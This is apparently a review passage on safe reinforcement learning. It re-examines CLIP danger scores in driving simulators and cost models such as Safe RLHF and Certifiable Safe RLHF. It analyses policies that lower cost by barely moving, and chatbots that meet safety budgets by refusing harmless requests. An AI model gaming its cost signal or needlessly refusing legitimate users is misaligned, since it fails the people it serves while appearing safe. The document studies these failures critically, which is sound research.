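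A larger weight wouldn't make the term work as a warning. If the weight were 40, or 4,000 times as large, the budget would effectively be about 20 instead of 25. Average danger scores in the racing simulator stayed between 0.607 and 0.629, so the budget would vary only between about 19.8 and 20.7. Setting the budget to 20 would have nearly the same effect.

Averaging also removes the timing information a warning needs, even with a perfect collision detector. One round covers 20,000 steps, or 20 racing episodes, and the average is the same whether the score rose before each collision or after it. The reward bonus acts at each step, so any useful warning would have to reach the policy through it.

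### Results on four tasks

Tetteh and Fleming compared PPO-Lagrangian with the full method on three levels of MetaDrive and on a task from Bullet Safety-Gym, where a car must reach a goal among puddles and a moving box. They call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, four times the budget.

| Task | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points |
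|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

CLIP made driving safer on Hard and more dangerous on Easy, with no clear effect on the other two tasks. Hard has denser traffic but also a larger map, with seven blocks instead of three, so the experiment doesn't show whether dense traffic is the reason CLIP helped there.

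Individual runs varied a lot. On Hard, the catastrophe rate ranged from 14% to 60% without CLIP and from 6% to 40% with it, though CLIP did better in nine of the ten pairs of runs that shared a random seed. The three runs on Easy are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if every run with CLIP had been worse than every run without it, an exact one-sided test would only just have reached a p-value of 0.05.

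Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of policies, five per MetaDrive level, with the same CLIP settings. These policies had catastrophe rates of 25.2% on Easy, 21.2% on Medium and 27.6% on Hard. Repeating the experiment moved the rates by about 7 to 8 points, which shows how much chance affects the results. On the four Hard seeds used in both sets, the rates differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the reported improvement of 12.2 points.

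Pooling both sets of runs gives a catastrophe rate of 22.1% on Hard, which reduces the improvement to 9.5 percentage points. On Easy, the pooled rate is 28.0%, still twice the rate without CLIP. These figures don't account for uncertainty in the baseline, which has no second set of runs.

The improvement on Medium seen in June disappeared in the September evaluation, which used 50 episodes per run instead of 20, kept traffic fixed and started a new simulator for each episode. The trained policies also differed, so the results don't show which change was responsible.

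Neither evaluation tested the policies on new roads. MetaDrive divides the requested scenario number by the size of its scenario pool and uses the remainder. In June, Tetteh and Fleming noticed that, with a pool of 100, scenario 10,007 became scenario 7, a training scenario. They reported fixing this by using a pool of 10,000, but the remainder is still 7. In September, they therefore treated all the MetaDrive results as performance on the training scenarios.

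### Low cost from little movement

A parked car in an empty lane has no collisions and a cost of zero. A method that makes the agent drive less lowers the agent's cost even if the agent hasn't learned to avoid anything.

This may explain part of the improvement on MetaDrive Hard. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without CLIP. Most of these episodes came from two of the ten training runs. As a rough check, leaving out all such episodes gives catastrophe rates of 27.2% with CLIP and 33.3% without it, which shrinks the gap from 12.2 to about 6 points.

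The average return on Hard improved from −653 to −468, but this is little evidence of better driving. Return and cost had a correlation of −0.995 across the MetaDrive runs, so return hardly measures progress separately from collisions.

The bonus may itself encourage passive driving. On MetaDrive it is about 0.06 per step, almost regardless of what the car does. If an episode ends when the car reaches its destination, driving faster means receiving the bonus for fewer steps. Tetteh and Fleming didn't test this explanation.

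The problem is worse on FormulaOne-L2. The track has seven goals, and no policy reached even the first one in any of 1,000 test episodes. The table shows averages for five methods, with distances in simulator units. "Progress" is how much closer the car got to the first goal.

| Method | Distance travelled | Progress | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores the cost | 5.69 | 2.29 | 342 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.47 | 1.05 | 86 |
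| CPO | 2.23 | 0.53 | 39 |
| CLIP without confidence | 2.14 | 0.55 | 23 |
| CLIP with confidence | 2.31 | 0.40 | 16 |

The method with the lowest cost also made the least progress. Distance doesn't fully explain the differences in cost, because the last three methods travelled similar distances at quite different costs. Dividing cost by distance still wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the barriers are concentrated near the goals and a car that stays near the start rarely meets one. A fair comparison would need policies that complete the same part of the route.

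Most of the high return from June came from the bonus. The full method had a return of 31.8 during training, but the same policies earned 0.06 when Tetteh and Fleming counted only the simulator's own reward. In a version without the confidence formula, the bonus made up 63.6 of a total return of 63.9. The claim that the method earned a substantial return within the budget therefore no longer holds.

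The choice of baseline reversed the safety result on this track. With CLIP, 8.0% of episodes were catastrophes. For PPO-Lagrangian, the rate was 18.3% with its original training settings but 2.5% with settings that matched the CLIP runs. The matched baseline removes the evidence that CLIP helps, although its two runs are too few to show that CLIP does harm.

### What the score responds to

In October, Tetteh and Fleming examined what CLIP's score measures. They applied it to policies trained without CLIP, so the score couldn't influence the driving. In the first test, they compared pictures from before 130 separate contacts with pictures from the same episodes when no contact was near. The score began to fall about 20 steps, or 0.8 seconds, before contact. It dropped by about 0.8 standard deviations, and the drop remained after they matched the pictures by distance, direction and time to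 the nearest hazards.

So the pictures contain some information about a crash before it happens. The margin between the safe and danger scores also falls before contact. This could be because CLIP recognises the danger, or only because a car about to crash is often pointing the wrong way, so its camera no longer shows a normal view of the track.

CLIP's reaction was stronger when the nearest hazard was far away, a drop of 1.37 standard deviations, than when it was near, a drop of 0.34 with an interval that includes zero. If CLIP were detecting hazards, its reaction should be strongest when they are close. With nothing within 45 degrees of straight ahead, the drop was 1.80, but this figure comes from only eight episodes. Tetteh and Fleming didn't formally test the differences between these groups.

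They also rescored the same pictures with different captions. The next table shows, in standard deviations, how the similarity to each group of captions changed before contact.

| Captions | Example | Change before contact |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | "centered on the track and driving safely" | −0.53 |
| Danger | "about to crash into the barrier" | −0.23 (interval includes zero) |
| Safe captions, negated | "not centered on the track" | −0.51 |
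| Absurd | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 (interval just includes zero) |
| Unrelated | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 |

Adding "not" to the safe captions made almost no difference. Within an episode, the scores for the original and negated captions had an average correlation of 0.95. PPO-CP's sentence encoder could have the same weakness. Scores for captions about fruit, violins and mountains moved the other way, probably because the pictures looked less and less like a racecar on a track.

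All eight original captions describe a car, and most give its position on the track. In CLIP's text encoder, the average similarity between a safe caption and a danger caption is 0.883, the same as between two safe captions. Tetteh and Fleming therefore scored pictures against the average of all eight captions, without contrasting safe and dangerous. This score kept 73% of the drop before contact.

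The contrast between safe and dangerous captions still contributes something. Of the 70 ways to split the eight captions into two equal groups, this one gave the third-largest drop in the margin. But measures that use no language also fell before contact. The number of edges in the picture fell about two thirds as much as the margin, and the variation in pixel values about half as much. With only three policies in this comparison, the difference between these measures and CLIP could be due to chance.

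### Other cameras and a constant score

The camera position mattered too. Tetteh and Fleming rendered the same racing episodes from four positions and found a clear drop in confidence only in the driver's view. They predicted that this view would also work best in two other simulated tasks, but it didn't. Three of the four views showed a drop in one task, and only the overhead views did in the other, PointGoal1.

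The hazards in PointGoal1 are flat discs that are almost invisible from the driver's position, which might explain the result. To test this, Tetteh and Fleming made the discs 30 times as tall without changing the robot's path. This gave the driver's view no clear advantage. A developer therefore has to test which camera works in each environment.

In MetaDrive, CLIP scored a view from above. Across 416 contacts, Tetteh and Fleming found no clear change in CLIP's confidence at any of the 51 time points they examined around contact. CLIP's confidence therefore gave no detectable warning, even though training with CLIP had reduced catastrophes in the same simulator.

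To test whether the reduction depended on the confidence, they trained new policies on MetaDrive Hard, one version with the confidence fixed at 0.85 and another with it copied from an unrelated episode.

| Version | Training runs | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No CLIP | 10 | 28.1% |
| Confidence from the current picture | 10 | 19.2% |
| Confidence fixed at 0.85 | 15 | 17.6% |
| Confidence from another episode | 15 | 21.0% |

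The fixed value worked at least as well as the real one, and the difference between them could easily be chance (p = 0.71). Compared with no CLIP, the fixed value reduced catastrophes by 10.6 points (p = 0.036). The experiment was designed to reliably detect only effects of 13.3 points or more, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the gain doesn't require information from the current picture. This may be slightly too strong. The September formula multiplies the confidence by the safe score, which also comes from the picture. If they kept the safe score, the agent still received some visual information, although CLIP's scores vary very little. Giving the agent a fixed bonus without using CLIP would be a cleaner test.

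The wording of the captions also had little effect on the training results. In September, Tetteh and Fleming had tried two other sets of captions, one of which used only "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation". All three sets reduced catastrophes on Hard, to between 19.4% and 22.2%, and increased them on Easy. One would expect this if the agent responds mainly to a nearly constant reward.

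### Larger and generative models

Some of these faults are specific to the small version of CLIP used in most of the tests, which has 151 million parameters. Tetteh and Fleming gave the same pictures and captions to a version with 428 million. The larger model's danger score did rise before contact, by 0.84 standard deviations, and the result held in all 200 repetitions with different comparison pictures. Its text encoder separates the safe and danger captions more clearly. The small model's danger score also rose when Tetteh and Fleming replaced its eight captions with two labels that were more distinct from each other, "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision".

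So the June claim about a rising danger score may be true of a better encoder. We still don't know whether that encoder reacts to the hazard or to the unusual view, because Tetteh and Fleming tested negated and unrelated captions only on the small version.

A generative vision-language model can answer a question about a picture as well as compare the picture with a caption. Tetteh and Fleming asked Qwen2-VL-7B, a 2024 model with seven billion parameters, whether a picture showed danger, and used the probability of "yes" over "no" as the danger score. With the eight captions, this score rose by 0.29 standard deviations before contact, and the rise was clear in 72% of the repetitions, compared with only 51% with the two labels. Despite its size, Qwen2-VL-7B gave a less reliable warning than the larger CLIP model.

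In the September training experiments on FormulaOne-L2, Tetteh and Fleming used Qwen2-VL-7B in the same supporting role as CLIP. The three runs ended with costs of 24.9, 34.0 and 77.7. They averaged 45.5, higher than CLIP's 30.5, but the interval for the difference runs from −9.6 to +46.9. Qwen2-VL-7B also scored fewer pictures than CLIP and used a different confidence formula, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a generative model.

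Its danger score has the same calibration problem as CLIP's. The average stayed between 0.58 and 0.65 throughout training, so using the score directly as a cost would add up to about 600 per episode. Each image also took about 110 milliseconds to process, around 15 times as long as with CLIP.

*VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to driving. According to Tetteh and Fleming, it uses a vision-language model to guide an agent that learns from stored data, and bases that guidance on futures generated by a world model. This could solve the timing problem in principle. If the world model predicts a crash two seconds ahead, the vision-language model only has to recognise the crash in the predicted scene. But the warning then depends on the world model, which may predict crashes poorly if its data contain few of them.

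Tetteh and Fleming didn't test VLM-SAFE, so their results don't show whether it shares CLIP's faults. A lower collision rate wouldn't show this either way, since a fixed confidence value also reduced catastrophes on MetaDrive Hard. To check, a developer could retrain the agent with the model's judgments replaced by a constant or by judgments from another episode. If the retrained agent drove just as safely and got just as far, the model's judgments weren't what made the original agent safe.

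## How are costs inferred when the agent's behaviour is itself text?

When the agent is a chatbot, the policy is itself a language model. Its answers are already text, so another language model can evaluate them without a camera or a text descriptor. The state is the conversation so far, each action adds a token, and an episode is usually one complete answer. A cost model scores the finished answer, so training needs one score per answer instead of one per step.

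However, the rules are harder to define. A simulator can record when a robot is on lava, but a conversation includes no record of whether an answer does harm. Whether an answer breaks the rule "keep private data private" depends on whose data they are, who is asking and what the owner agreed to. People often disagree about such cases, which limits how accurate any cost can be. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators agreed about safety only 66.5% of the time.

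### A cost learned from comparisons and labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a score learned from people's preferences. Safe RLHF splits this score into a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. Its annotators labelled each answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violation. They then compared answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

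The cost model starts from LLaMA-7B, a pre-trained language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number. Annotators follow the written rule, and the cost model learns from their judgments without receiving the 14 categories as input, so a new rule would need new labels.

For each pair, let $C_w$ be the cost of the answer that people found more harmful and $C_l$ the cost of the other. The label $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. Training minimises

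$$\mathcal L_C=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(C_w-C_l)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(s_wC_w)+\log\sigma(s_lC_l)\big].$$

Suppose an answer that explains how to launder money has a cost of 1.5, and a refusal has a cost of −0.5. The comparison adds −log σ(2) = 0.13 to the loss. The labels add 0.20 for the harmful answer and 0.47 for the refusal, for a total of 0.80. The refusal adds most because its cost is only just below zero, so training pushes it further down. Labels are necessary because comparisons determine only the differences between costs. Adding 10 to every cost would leave the comparison term unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the cost above which an answer counts as harmful.

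Unlike the costs in earlier sections, these can be negative, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Nine answers that each have a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which is within a budget of zero. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every answer, then replaced it with a limit on the average. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain that neural networks can hardly solve the stricter per-answer version because it covers every possible response.

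The Lagrange multiplier follows a slightly different rule from the one in the opening section:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k-H),$$

where $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of the cost and $\alpha$ is a step size. With a multiplier of 1, a step size of 0.01 and an average cost 2 above the budget, the new multiplier is about 1.02. The logarithm keeps it above zero.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

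Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest version to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators considered harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. A tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks went into the evaluation, so some of the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

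As judged by GPT-4, the adaptive multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of the seven fixed penalty weights, which ranged from 0.01 to 100.

The first cost model correctly classified 95.6% of answers as safe or unsafe, compared with 84.5% and 85.9% for the next two. The later rounds included prompts designed to provoke harm, which may explain the drop. Each model was tested on data from its own round, so these figures don't measure its accuracy on prompts from elsewhere.

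Researchers still use Dai and colleagues' work. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors, including the high-confidence method of Chittepu and colleagues. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its cost from the cost model that Dai and colleagues released. Any fault in that model therefore affects later studies that use it.

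Du and colleagues avoid training a separate cost model. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without first learning a score. The policy's own probabilities then stand in for the cost:

$$c(x,y)=\frac1\lambda\Big(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)+\text{a term that depends only on }x .$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting policy and $\beta$ a weight that keeps the new policy close to it. A first round of DPO on helpfulness comparisons supplies the reward differences. The method trains two models instead of three, which saves memory. However, its theory assumes that people's comparisons follow one true cost function. The method also has no separate cost model that an auditor could use to count false alarms.

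### Can comparisons make a harmless answer look harmful?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) objects to learning a cost from comparisons. When annotators compare two harmless answers, training still pushes the cost of one above the other. Five answers also have only five safety labels but can form ten pairs, and Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels.

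In their example, a very safe answer has a fixed cost of −0.9. A second answer is also safe, but people always find it more harmful than the first. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the best cost $C$ for the second answer satisfies

$$\frac NK=\sigma(C)\,\big(1+e^{\,C+0.9}\big).$$

For five answers, $N/K$ is 2 and $C$ is about 0.1. The cost model would classify the answer as unsafe even though it is labelled safe.

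But this calculation doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. Their loss averages over pairs, and every pair includes the labels of both answers, so an answer in four comparisons has its label counted four times. If each comparison in the example comes with a label, $C$ settles at −0.45, on the safe side of zero. The example also treats all ten comparisons as if they were between the same two answers, although a set of five answers contains that pair only once.

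The correction holds more generally. When a safe answer's cost is zero, its label lowers the cost with a gradient of exactly ½, while a comparison with a lower-cost answer raises it with a gradient below ½. So if the labels are consistent and the model is flexible enough to fit them, comparisons can't raise a safe answer's cost above zero. Another of Pandit and colleagues' examples is meant to show that the loss is large even when the costs are in the right order, but it swaps the safe answer with the more harmful one. With the two answers in the correct places, the loss is about 0.44 instead of 12.2.

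A real cost model can still make the mistake because it must generalise from imperfect labels. Pandit and colleagues found that Dai and colleagues' model gave a high cost to a reply telling a novelist to "call a locksmith or wait", and attribute this to alarming words such as "lockpick".

### A yes-or-no cost and a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues trained their cost model only on safety labels. It outputs the estimated probability that an answer is unsafe. They started from LLaMA-2-7B-chat and trained its top six layers and a new output layer on 2,500 labelled answers. Annotators had to label an answer unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user's intention.

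The policy then maximises

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi)-H\big)$$

with a fixed weight $\lambda$. If the weight is 30 and the average cost is 0.1 above the budget, the penalty is 3. Within the budget there is no penalty, so extra caution gains nothing. A fixed weight avoids the swings of a multiplier, but someone has to choose it. At a weight of 30, all answers fell in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, remained unsafe.

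Dai and colleagues had also tried using a safety classifier's score as the cost, and it reduced harm much less than their full cost model did. The two groups used different classifiers and training data, so neither result is enough to tell whether comparisons help.

### Testing the cost models

In one test, Pandit and colleagues trained their cost model on Dai and colleagues' data and compared both models on 1,000 answers, 534 of which were unsafe. The percentages below are calculated from the counts they report.

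| Cost model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 100% | 90.6% | 55.9% |
| Pandit and colleagues | 98.5% | 4.7% | 96.0% |

The first row implies an accuracy of 57.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the 85.8% that Dai and colleagues reported for a cost model trained on all three rounds. Their plots also show a cost model splitting Alpaca's answers about evenly around zero, close to the 53% that people called harmful. A misplaced threshold could produce perfect recall and false alarms on nearly all harmless answers. Reporting the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would help rule this out. The second row's result may be partly due to the newer base model as well as the simpler loss.

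Another test suggests that the new cost model misses more harm than one would expect from its 98.5% recall. Pandit and colleagues collected answers to 1,000 of their own test prompts, and people checked the answers that the cost model had passed as safe. Of these, 72 of 786 were unsafe for the policy trained with Safe RLHF, and 56 of 898 for their own policy. Even if every flagged answer was unsafe, the model caught only 214 of 286 unsafe answers (75%) from the first policy and 102 of 158 (65%) from the second. This upper limit on recall is lower for the policy trained against this cost model, as one would expect if training mainly removes the violations that the model detects.

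These prompts came from the same collection as the training data. XSTest, an outside benchmark, contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Pandit and colleagues' cost model scored 0.96 on the answers of their own policy, compared with 0.92 for human judges and 0.32 for Dai and colleagues' model.

A higher score isn't necessarily better. The counts make sense only if the score rises whenever a judge passes an answer as safe, whether the prompt was harmless or harmful. A model that passed every answer would then score 1. On this reading, people passed 416 of the 450 answers and the cost model passed 434, so it missed at least 18 of the 34 answers that people considered unsafe. The result supports the claim that alarming words cause fewer false positives, but suggests poor recall on unfamiliar prompts.

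### What "certifiable" means

The certificate is a theorem about the fixed penalty. If every answer's reward has absolute value at most $R_{\max}$, and $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy under the penalty exceeds the budget by at most $\epsilon$. It also earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the budget.

The proof assumes that this second policy's average reward isn't negative. Reward models often give negative scores, in which case the required weight doubles to $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$. If rewards range from −10 to 10, a weight of 30 guarantees only that the average cost exceeds the budget by no more than 0.67, which is a weak guarantee when costs range from 0 to 1. Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate weight by experiment and don't use $R_{\max}$. The theorem also applies to the exact optimum, which PPO may not find.

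Most importantly, the theorem limits only the learned cost, not actual harm, a limitation it shares with Chittepu and colleagues' statistical test.

The human tests of the trained policy are therefore better evidence of safety. Across 1,172 prompts, people found Pandit and colleagues' policy less harmful than the Safe RLHF policy in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. They found it more helpful in 602 cases and less helpful in 503. On 120 jailbreak prompts, Pandit and colleagues' policy gave 106 safe answers, against 22 for Safe RLHF. This difference is larger, but it is weaker evidence because Pandit and colleagues judged safety with their own cost model, which they had also used to train the policy.

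They also trained one policy for each combination of cost model and penalty, and people judged the answers.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Adaptive | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Dai and colleagues | Fixed | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Adaptive | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Fixed | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new cost model alone added 11 percentage points to the share of safe answers, and the fixed penalty alone added 6. Together they added almost 30. Some of this difference may be chance, because there was only one policy per combination.

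A cost model can also filter answers after training. For each of 80 prompts, Pandit and colleagues generated ten answers and kept the one with the highest reward after the penalty. An expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF. But Pandit and colleagues' analysis confirms that generating more answers isn't always better when the scores contain errors, as with other forms of over-optimisation.

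### Learning the rule from good and bad examples

In April 2025, Chua and colleagues proposed learning the rule itself from examples of good and bad behaviour. Their method infers a reward and one or more costs, then trains a policy on them. In one pair of examples, the good answer to a question about the capital of France is "Paris", while the bad answer says "Berlin" and insults the user. That pair can't show whether the rule forbids errors, insults or both, so the method would need examples with only one of the two faults.

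Chua and colleagues tested only a small part of this plan. Their agent moved through a grid of 25 rooms and received observations as sentences, such as "You are in room (2, 3)". One room was dangerous, and a second became dangerous during training. The learned "rule" was a table of the estimated probability of a violation for each of the four moves in each room. The table contained no readable sentences, and the experiment didn't involve a chatbot.

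The examples also came from a program that knew which rooms were dangerous. With the learned table, the agent entered a dangerous room 0.83 times per episode before the change and 1.52 times after it. Without any constraint, it did so 1.76 times before the change and 2.59 times after.

Chua and colleagues then used DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, as the policy. It never entered a dangerous room, but it reached the goal in only 20% of cases, compared with 90% for the same model with a hand-written constraint. The reported spread across the ten trials is consistent with the agent always reaching the goal in two trials and never in the other eight. An agent that fails to cross the grid can easily avoid the two dangerous rooms, so the zero violations are weak evidence that it learned a useful rule.

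### A judge's verdict as a training signal

A pre-trained judge could avoid new labels, as the yes-or-no verdict did in SMALL. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to chatbots, but its reward is the judge's estimated probability that an answer is safe, with no separate cost or budget. Its training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

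On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks fell to 4.0% and 15.3% in two runs with a Llama model. Replacing the judge's probability with a yes or no weakened the effect, perhaps because two bad answers then often get the same score even if one is worse. The judge cost about $2 per run.

A probability would be harder to use as a cost because the values for harmless behaviour alone could exceed a strict budget, as with CLIP's danger score.

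An agent that takes actions can also violate a constraint by failing to act. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a language-model agent makes clinical decisions, including whether to refer a patient. After training with a version of GRPO that uses Lagrange multipliers, the agent missed 82.1% of the referrals it should have made, compared with 83.6% after ordinary GRPO with one combined reward. The safety multiplier was capped at 6 to keep training stable. Once a multiplier reaches its cap, the penalty weight can't increase further, even if the policy is still over budget. The result shows that constrained training can leave a large safety gap, but it doesn't show how well a judge applies a written rule.

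### When false alarms become refusals

A chatbot can lower its cost by refusing to answer. Suppose a cost model wrongly flags 4.7% of harmless answers and the budget allows only 2% of answers to be flagged. Even a policy that never says anything harmful must change at least 2.7% of its answers to meet the budget. Replacing them with refusals is an easy way to do so if the cost model rarely flags refusals.

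The refusals wouldn't be spread evenly, because false alarms concentrate on certain words and topics. A refusal rate of 3% could mean that the chatbot turns away nearly everyone who asks about locks, poisons or computer security, including novelists, worried parents and students. Refusals can cause false alarms too. Dai and colleagues' cost model flagged a reply that called an attempt to obtain government secrets "dangerous and unethical", so training could favour refusals that give no reason.

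A strict budget has a similar effect even without false alarms. In their second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues required an average cost of at most −3. A policy whose answers all had a cost of −1 would exceed that budget, even though the cost model classified every answer as harmless. The multiplier would rise and push the policy towards still safer answers, including refusals. The reward for helpfulness counteracts this, and in their experiment the model did become more helpful overall.

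In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, all 15 versions of the Llama model trained on the safety judge alone did worse than the original on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Adding a reward for helpful answers to ordinary prompts raised the win rate against the original to 59.4% and 53.2% in two runs. A Qwen model trained with the same addition still did worse than its original.

None of these figures measures the rate of needless refusals. Pandit and colleagues' human judgments come closer, because they include the share of all answers that were safe but unhelpful. This was 3.3% for the full method and 4.8% for Safe RLHF, but 9.7% when the new cost model was combined with the adaptive multiplier. These answers can include poor answers as well as refusals, and some of the refusals may have been justified. The XSTest scores don't isolate needless refusals either, because refusing to answer a harmless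 question also counts as a safe answer. To measure them, people would have to read the trained policy's answers to harmless prompts on sensitive topics and count how often it declined to help.
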